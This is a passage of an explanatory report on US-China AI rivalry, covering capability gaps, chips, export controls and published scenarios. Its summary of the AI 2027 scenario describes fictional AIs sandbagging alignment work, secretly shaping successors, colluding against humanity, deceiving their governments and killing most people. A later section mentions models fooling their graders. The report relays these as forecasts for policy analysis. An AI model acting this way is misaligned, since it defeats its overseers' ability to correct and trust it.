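# How US-China relations could shape the next decade of AI development

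## Where do the United States and China stand in AI, and why might their relations matter?

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai by some months. The two countries are also military and economic rivals, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. Their relations (such as what they refuse to sell each other, what they disclose about accidents, and what each believes the other is planning) could affect how carefully companies build these systems and who ends up controlling them.

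Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the group without getting worse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after newer American models had overtaken it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American models are closed, meaning that customers use them through the developer's service and cannot download them.

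The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI takes over most of the work that now needs skilled people, including AI research. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, more loosely, for advanced AI in general.) Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. These are separate possibilities, since AI could take over most skilled work without becoming superintelligent, and people could lose control of a system well short of superintelligence.

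### How far behind are Chinese models?

The capability gap is the number of months it takes for a Chinese model to match the best American model. To measure it, a tester scores many models on the same problems, finds when an American model first reached a given Chinese model's score, and counts the months from then until the Chinese model's release.

The size of the US lead over China matters to policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, so a larger lead would leave more time for caution. Nobody has settled how large the lead should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

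Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a comparison running to about the end of 2025, it found that every top-scoring model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September, scores about 145. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap represents between seven and eight months of progress.

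The US government makes its own estimates of the gap through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, based on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a gap of six months. The two results concern different companies' models, and the July tests left out abstract reasoning, so the drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up.

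*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Alexander Barry gives Epoch AI's figure for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, but they are relevant to China because the leading open models are Chinese.

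These numbers differ partly because the testers give the models different tasks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). It did far worse at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the strongest American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

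It also matters who wrote the tests and whether developers could have seen them. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had written and kept private. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that DeepSeek's account of V4 Pro was also more favorable than CAISI's private test results. The size of the gap also depends on which American models are included and how they are tested. CAISI's July comparison included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, and CAISI switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability. A comparison of only what the public can use would show a smaller gap.

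Percentage estimates of the gap deserve the least weight. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. His figure comes from a single leaderboard on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a different ranking, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower.

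The gap between two models is small on easy tests because both solve nearly every problem. On one of CAISI's school mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The average gap across both kinds of test therefore depends mostly on how many easy ones are included.

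For the first half of 2026, a general gap of six to eight months fits the measurements best, though the gap on the hardest cyber work is wider than the monthly figures suggest. How the gap has changed since is less clear. The November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which puts the gap at up to nine months. It links the slippage to tighter American rules on renting out chips and to new defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities at low cost). The gap may plausibly have widened, but the article gives no measurement to support the nine-month figure, and it treats Epoch AI's cyber figure as a measure of intelligence in general.

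### Chips, electricity, people and money

The largest American advantage is in compute. US export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries, keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet replace them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as its American counterpart Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic has a stake in the issue because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, but a comparison of individual chips also favours Nvidia. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

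National shares of the world's compute are harder to measure than the output of two firms. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a count of the chips in China misses part of what they use. If Washington tightens its restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, according to one estimate that Anthropic quotes. China would then have roughly 8% of the two countries' combined total. These figures are a projection, not a count of compute in 2026.

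China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, and cheap power helps offset the higher electricity use of less efficient chips. Qian argues that this advantage is smaller than it looks, because industry uses almost two-thirds of the electricity China consumes and because training a frontier model also requires advanced chips and memory. This seems right for the next few years, but spare electricity could matter much more over a decade if China learns to make better chips.

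Both countries have advantages in AI talent. China produces four times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics each year as the United States, Ryan Hass notes in *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection of essays from Brookings, a Washington think tank. But many of the best of them work in the United States. Qian reports that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, Qian adds, and offer less compute for experiments. The American advantage depends on the country continuing to welcome these researchers, which poor relations could change.

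American companies have far more money. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index, as cited by Caixin Global. Z.ai, the first large Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, had $105 million in revenue in 2025, though investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. Lea expects that China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, because companies are in a price war in a home market with more than 1,100 language models.

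China hopes to make up the difference through adoption. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that it can gain more by putting cheap, good-enough models into factories, machines and foreign markets. Anthropic warns that wide use of slightly weaker AI could outweigh a deficit in intelligence, but notes that businesses have so far adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Qian is more sceptical, and thinks outsiders often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements.

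### How relations could change the outcome

Relations between the two governments could make the transition to advanced AI go better or worse by at least five routes.

1. Competition could push companies to cut safety work. If Chinese models come level with American ones, or close to it, Anthropic expects developers in both countries to release models faster and with less testing, and governments to put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

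2. Fear of the other side's AI could lead to sabotage or war. R. David Edelman, in the Brookings collection, recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing each suspected the other of putting AI in or near control of nuclear weapons. Suspicion of that kind can drive military planning whether or not it is true.

3. Whoever leads may gain lasting power over everyone else. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest the rest, and Anthropic fears that AI will free the Chinese Communist Party from that need. The mechanism would work for any government or company that escaped its usual checks, so an American lead alone would not remove the danger.

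4. Dangerous models could spread to third parties. Whoever downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, as CAISI warns in its report on GLM-5.2, and Patricia Kim of Brookings considers terrorists and rogue states the real wild card because they have less to lose than either great power. Restraint by one country achieves little if companies in the other publish the same abilities.

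5. The two governments could agree on limits. In November 2024 their presidents pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, after long preparation by unofficial experts, and AI was again on the agenda of their 2026 summits. Kim's caution about the nuclear pledge applies to any successor: what counts is whether each side carries it out and can check that the other has.

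The same policy can both help and harm. Restricting China's supply of chips, for example, may relieve American companies of some pressure to rush, but it may also persuade Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back, which would make sabotage more likely and agreement harder. Melanie Sisson, another of the Brookings contributors, writes that relations were already deteriorating when the chip controls of October 2022 made them sharply worse.

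### Why the coming decade?

Some forecasts place the most important developments in AI within the next few years. Anthropic expects "transformative AI", roughly a country's worth of geniuses running in a data centre, by 2028. In April 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, Axios reported. One reason to expect rapid progress is that AI now helps to build its successors. A developer with more compute can run more experiments, find better training methods and use the resulting model to find even better ones. If this feedback loop becomes strong, a six-month lead could grow much larger, and the US and Chinese governments would have to manage the transition with whatever trust and agreements they had when it began.

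Many forecasters expect the transition much later, towards the middle of the century. They can point to slow progress in the physical world. Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's index cites a 12% success rate for robots on real-world tasks and describes the field as entering a phase of diminishing technological returns. Progress at the frontier does not clearly support either camp. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, whereas a runaway loop should make it curve upward. But the line is more than twice as steep as the line for models that do not reason step by step before answering, so one change of method has already sped up progress.

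The decade also matters if the slow forecasts are right. China would have time to build its own chip industry, and its electricity and engineers would matter more. Hass expects the two countries to develop AI side by side, with neither holding a decisive edge. Ten years is long enough for them to get used to either consulting each other or reacting with alarm. It is also long enough that a seven-month gap in 2026 is poor evidence of who will be ahead when the transition comes.

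## What futures have analysts described?

To look beyond the 2026 gap, analysts have written scenarios, which are dated stories about what governments, companies and AI systems might do next. The writer has to specify who moves first and why the other side reacts as it does, so a reader can object to one step without rejecting the rest. Some analysts offer their scenarios as forecasts. Others are promoting a policy or describing a future they hope for, and it would be unfair to judge those scenarios by whether they come true.

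### AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over the work of AI research. The group drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments and companies in a crisis. Such games show which moves players find natural under pressure, but they are fairly weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

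AI 2027 describes a scenario in which two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, compete to build advanced AI. In mid-2026, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months and China has roughly 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader merges the country's best AI researchers into one collective and sends most new chips to a guarded site at a nuclear power plant, but China still falls behind. In February 2027, its spies steal the weights (the trained parameters) of Agent-2, a model that OpenBrain has not released to the public. In less than two hours, they copy roughly three terabytes in fragments from about 25 servers, moving data off each one too slowly to stand out in the data centre's traffic. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks, and both countries move forces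 around Taiwan.

The stolen model helps DeepCent less than Beijing hoped, because OpenBrain has twice the compute. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a newer model, Agent-4, and they make about a year's progress in algorithms every week. DeepCent is two months behind. Then OpenBrain's staff notice that Agent-4's work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, improves when they add random noise to the model, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing it badly. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, the government steps in, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

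In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, mainly because China is so close. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. China's leader, frightened by the American lead and by his researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions for a pause. The President refuses because the United States is winning. Each country's AI then urges its generals to arm against the other country. In 2029 the governments agree to stop the build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which they believe will look after both nations. But the two AIs have made a deal with each other at humanity's expense. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

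The slowdown ending starts from the same committee. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, questions isolated copies, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement reasons in readable English, so people can spot plotting, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. To recover it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

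In *AI 2027*, the United States has five times as much compute as China. China wants both countries to slow down and considers war if they don't. Talks in December 2027 produce no agreement, mostly for political reasons. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to check compliance, but neither government fully trusts the checks or wants to appear to be giving in. The United States tightens its export controls instead.

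In this ending, both countries have AI far beyond human ability by mid-2028. The American system is loyal to its overseers, and the Chinese one is only pretending to be. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts and offer them a series of tests. China runs the tests in data centres that its own AI may already control, and the results show no problems. In July the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to the power behind each of them, and draft a peace treaty for public use. As in the other ending, a jointly designed AI enforces the deal. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that run only that AI, until a country that broke the treaty would have to fight most of its own machines. The American AI reports the secret terms to the White House, while the Chinese AI hides them from Beijing. Around 2030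 the Chinese Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have helped to plan, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is led by the United States.

In both endings of AI 2027, the two governments never negotiate a working agreement themselves. Talks fail or Washington refuses them, and the treaties that do take effect come from AIs, with at least one government deceived about what it is signing. Whether the scenario ends in extinction or prosperity depends on a single decision by an American committee, followed by a good deal of luck. In the prosperous ending, researchers have to work out how to align the next generation of models within about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this path, though they consider it the most likely way for people to stay in control from such a bad starting point.

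### Scenarios from American AI companies

In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the outcome depends on earlier decisions by a different group, US policymakers in 2026. In the first scenario, they act against chip smuggling, stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines and make distillation harder. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much stronger model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI finds few buyers outside a small group of autocracies. More countries side with the US, which gains leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

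In the second scenario Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get further into other countries' infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres that run on older Chinese chips, especially in poorer countries. China can spare those chips because its own developers have American ones, some bought under licence and others smuggled or rented abroad.

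In Anthropic's bad future, the gap in model quality in 2028 would be a few months, roughly the same as in early 2026. The harm would come from China's faster adoption and from how much more powerful Anthropic expects all the leading models to be by then. Policy has moved slightly towards the first scenario. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to restrict remote access to American chips. The Senate had not passed the bill by May, but Washington had tightened its rules on renting out chips by November.

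Anthropic's two futures both leave out an AI that people cannot control and a China that fights to avoid losing. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, whereas in *AI 2027* such an advantage leads Beijing to consider war. Both are guesses about how leaders would act in a situation they have never faced, and much policy depends on which is right.

OpenAI sets out four futures in *The Prompt* (2025), a series of policy notes. Some are led by the United States and some by China, depending on compute, adoption and trust. *AI Global Scenario Planning* calls the most favourable one for Washington "America's AI Century". In this future, the United States clears the bottlenecks that slow infrastructure construction, adds compute on a huge scale and opens a commanding lead in both the quality and the worldwide use of its models. "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics"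 starts with a loosening of export controls. China starts all four futures short of advanced chips and distrusted by buyers in some important markets.

DataFunTalk concludes in *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* that China could win in two of the four scenarios. OpenAI itself is more optimistic, concluding that the United States has a clear path to lasting leadership if it does not underestimate its rival. In these scenarios, the two countries compete over markets and infrastructure, and the winner emerges gradually, depending on how much each country builds and who buys it.

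### RAND's scenarios

Some years earlier, RAND, an American research institute, asked the broader question of who might control AI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) outlined four possible answers in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, then asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to find flaws in them.

In the first scenario, American companies develop AI with little interference and the government buys what they invent. In the second, fear of catastrophe leads the US government, perhaps with close allies such as Britain, to take over the computing resources, algorithms and talent, as it did for the atomic bomb. Other governments start their own programmes to avoid being left behind, and an arms race may follow. In the third, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that surprises Western officials, who had not taken the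 possibility seriously, and American generals fear that they have lost their military edge. In the fourth, governments, companies and universities from many countries form a consortium that pools computing resources and tests AI systems jointly.

The 2023 paper is useful now mainly as a record of what informed people expected. The experts thought China was highly unlikely to make a major new advance, but better placed to build existing AI into its factories and weapons. The second judgement is still close to a common view. American companies have led, as in the first scenario, but none of the three organisations in the Chinese surprise scenario is among the developers whose models lead in China in 2026. Pavel and colleagues also thought that AI had no obvious input for governments to control, since data and computing power were widely available. Anthropic's scenarios are based on the opposite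 view, that advanced chips are scarce enough for Washington to ration.

A later RAND report covers artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually defined as AI that can match people at most mental work. RAND's researchers interviewed experts and wrote scenarios for how the world might govern AGI and how each arrangement would affect the balance of power. The 2023 paper focused on who would control AI development, while the later report gives equal weight to the rules for AGI and to who builds it.

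### Futures in which the two governments agree

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, followed its forecast with a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to ban "intelligence explosions", runaway versions of the feedback loop in which AI helps to build its successors, and each side can check that the other is complying. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread control of the technology widely and keep open the option of turning back. Economic growth still roughly doubles every year.

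The deal leaves several companies in several countries developing AI, so no single winner emerges. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should open up everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Kevin Frazier of Lawfare called the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by describing in detail how it would play out.

The scenario depends on two mutually suspicious governments signing an agreement, though a year earlier the same group thought it most plausible that such talks would achieve nothing. Kokotajlo accepts the difficulty, but told Axios that it was still right to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably would not listen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list. Semafor reports that critics who want faster AI progress reject the idea that superintelligence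 will inevitably destroy humanity, and so reject the plan's reason for a pause. A writer at Faster, Please! finds one of the plan's main premises so absurd that he would dismiss the rest. That would be reasonable for a forecast, which fails if any step is impossible, but it is too strict for a proposal, which is useful if it shows how much the world would have to change before the plan could work.

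China may not want such a deal. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, Hajdari (2026) observed that employees at leading American companies were asking Washington in July 2026 to help slow the pace, but Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down. This is consistent with *AI 2027*, where China asks for a pause only once it is losing badly. It is a bigger problem for *Plan A*, which needs China to agree before the outcome is clear.

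*U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible future in which the two countries coexist by the mid-2030s through a general political bargain. The United States accepts China's growth while balancing its power in Asia. China settles for near equality in East Asia and a larger role in the world, and does not step up efforts to take Taiwan by force. A rough military balance then makes nuclear arms control possible, and technological separation stops getting worse. Finally, the two countries develop shared norms for AI and cooperate on climate and health. Agreement on AI follows from better relations in this future, whereas in *Plan A* rivals agree because they fear AI.

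### The scenarios compared

The endings below are good or bad in the judgement of the people who wrote them.

| Scenario | Date | What decides the outcome | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | November 2023 | Who controls AI development | An international consortium builds and tests AI jointly | A Chinese breakthrough or an American takeover sets off military rivalry |
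| Chivvis and colleagues | October 2024 | Whether each country limits its ambitions | Stable coexistence by the mid-2030s | War between the two countries |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Whether an American committee shuts down a suspect model | People keep control, under American dominance | AI wipes out humanity in 2030 |
| OpenAI | About 2025 | Compute, adoption and trust | A commanding American lead in models and markets | Chinese AI leads the world |
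| Anthropic | May 2026 | US policy on chips and distillation | American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 | Near parity, with faster adoption in China |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | Whether the two countries sign a deal they can verify | Superintelligence in 2040, with power widely spread | An unchecked race to superintelligence |

### What do they assume, and what do they leave out?

Except for Pavel and colleagues, analysts who put AI at the centre of their accounts treat compute as the main source of AI power, and AI power as the main source of national power. They also tend to treat each country as a single actor. In *AI 2027* the Chinese state absorbs its AI companies, and Anthropic describes an ecosystem under the Communist Party's control. In practice, Chinese developers compete fiercely on price and want revenue from abroad, so their interests may not match Beijing's. These analysts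 also give the rest of the world a small role, mostly as onlookers or customers. In *AI 2027* Europe has too little capability to matter, and Anthropic mentions the countries of the Global South chiefly as buyers of Chinese data centres.

The assumption of rapid progress matters most for timing. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. In the slowest, "The Plateau", the models of 2026 still fail at basic reasoning, run short of training data and learn to fool the software that grades them. The steady rise in Epoch AI's index is evidence against a plateau in 2026, but one could still come later. The coexistence that Chivvis and colleagues describe would then be a better guide than scenarios with a superintelligence treaty, because the two governments could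 adjust at the usual pace of politics. CFG still expects upheaval in a plateau, because wide use of today's AI is enough to change how people work.

The scenarios differ in how fully they address the risk that the winner will misuse its power. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some of the executives and officials who control the strongest AI fantasise about taking over the world. The AI's reasoning is readable, which makes it hard to give it secret loyalties, and every member of the committee can read the others' conversations with it, so none of them gets superhuman help with a plot. The small group in charge then governs mostly well, which seems optimistic. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published a separate story, by Alex Kastner, in which a chief executive quietly takes over the world, which does not happen in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's good ending has no comparable treatment of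 misuse and assumes that a lead of up to two years, held by American companies and officials, will serve democracy.

Commercial interest may explain some of the gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, and the future each prefers would be good for its business. Anthropic asks Washington to tighten chip controls and promote American AI abroad. OpenAI's preferred future begins with fewer obstacles to building data centres. Their arguments could still be right, but American developers don't slow down in either company's preferred future. RAND, a non-profit, funded its AGI report from gifts and its own income. The AI Futures Project is also a non-profit, though its members have staked their reputations on rapid progress.

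A government has to plan for more than one of these futures. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sorts the possibilities into eight worlds to expose hidden assumptions, and argues for an American strategy that can adapt as it becomes clearer which world has arrived. By that standard, steps that help whether progress is fast or slow, such as better protection for model weights, look more attractive than policies that assume one timeline.

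### How has AI 2027 held up?

*AI 2027* has made the most checkable claims of these scenarios, and many have held up. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits it with foreseeing the rapid spread of coding agents (AI systems that write and change software with little supervision) in early 2026. He helped write the scenario, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight. The capability gap is a cleaner test, since the scenario put China about six months behind the US in mid-2026 and the measured gap at that time was six to eight months. One development came earlier than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds a model from the public in January 2027, but Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

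The clearest miss in *AI 2027* is the structure of the industry, where it has a single American company three to nine months ahead of the others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and its new scenario puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. This changes the central decision about whether to pause, because a company with rivals that close would lose its lead at home before China caught up. An agreement with Beijing alone would not remove the pressure to hurry.

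China has also departed from the scenario in *AI 2027*, which has Beijing start to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026. Chinese companies were still competing with one another that October, and they have found other ways to keep up. American companies say their models are being distilled through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. In *AI 2027*, the largest transfer of ability comes from a single theft, which better security might have stopped. Gradual gains through customer accounts and rented chips are harder to prevent and give neither government an obvious moment of crisis.

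The dates forecast in *AI 2027* have shifted. Later notes to the report explain that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half. Then, on 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. Two revisions in opposite directions within 16 months suggest that readers should not rely heavily on the exact year.

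Nearly all the story's events in US-China relations are still in the future, with the theft, the failed talks and the threat of war all set in 2027 or later. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned from the start that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026. Until then they could extend existing trends in compute and test scores, but no such trend exists for how a Chinese leader would respond to falling permanently behind.

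## Would a larger American lead make the transition go better?

Many people in Washington and in American AI companies believe that the transition to advanced AI would go better if the United States were further ahead of China. American models led by roughly six to eight months in the first half of 2026. Anthropic wants to extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028, mostly by keeping American chips and models away from Chinese developers. The benefit of a larger lead depends on what it would make possible, and on whether the United States could keep it and would use it well.

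### What is a lead supposed to achieve?

Supporters of a lead usually begin with the fear that AI will let a dictatorship watch and arrest people without relying on human staff, who sometimes refuse. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper and more thorough. This is plausible, but it is a weaker reason for an American lead than it first appears, because China built the Xinjiang system with AI far less capable than the models of 2026. It could go on monitoring its own citizens with second-best models however far ahead the United States was, so a lead would mainly affect what Beijing could do to people outside China.

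The next premise is that whoever leads sets the rules. This is hard to test in general, but a more concrete version concerns who gets to use a dangerous ability first. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software flaws by itself and chain them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had made those repairs. China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

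This is a good argument for a lead at least as long as defenders need to patch their systems, which may be months. It gives less support to the claim that the leader will set the world's norms. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and anyone who downloads one can ignore rules made in Washington or Beijing.

A lead might also allow more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of a year or two would leave room to slow down when a system looked dangerous, while a lead of a month or two would not. Anthropic's chief executive has also argued that a larger lead would give democracies more room to slow down.

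Anthropic also argues that it matters who builds the dangerous systems first because Chinese developers take less care. In 2025 only three of the 13 top Chinese developers published any safety test results. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are for older models, although a 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 found a similar weakness. They also concern misuse by people, and a developer that is good at making its model refuse requests for weapons advice may still be unable to tell whether the model is pursuing goals of its own.

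Finally, supporters expect a lead to give Washington leverage, which seems the weakest of their four premises. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Aschenbrenner imagined a dominant American-led coalition offering China a share in the benefits of superintelligence in return for accepting limits. But a large American lead would give the United States less reason to offer a deal, even as it gave China more to gain from one. China may also suspect that any limits would lock it into second place. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, China offers large concessions and the American President turns them down because he is ahead, and both governments behave plausibly.

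### How do export controls work?

Washington can limit China's supply of chips, though not its talent, data or electricity. American companies design the best chips, and a handful of companies in allied countries make them and the machines that produce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to most applications for licences to make these sales, meaning it will refuse unless the applicant can show a good reason not to.

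The controls extend to chips made abroad with American technology. According to National Law Review (2026), such a chip stays under US law after a foreign company builds it into a server. Its owner may also need a licence to transfer it to someone else, even within the same country.

To decide which chips are too powerful, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, which many American data centres still use, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. The later H200 has the same processing performance and better memory. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, both exceed the control threshold almost tenfold.

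BIS also restricts what China needs to make its own chips. Chinese factories cannot get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

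US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In 2025 Washington also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with the controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, helped get the ban on chip sales reversed, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

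### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to Chinese buyers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The rule that followed, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and it may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users off the chips.

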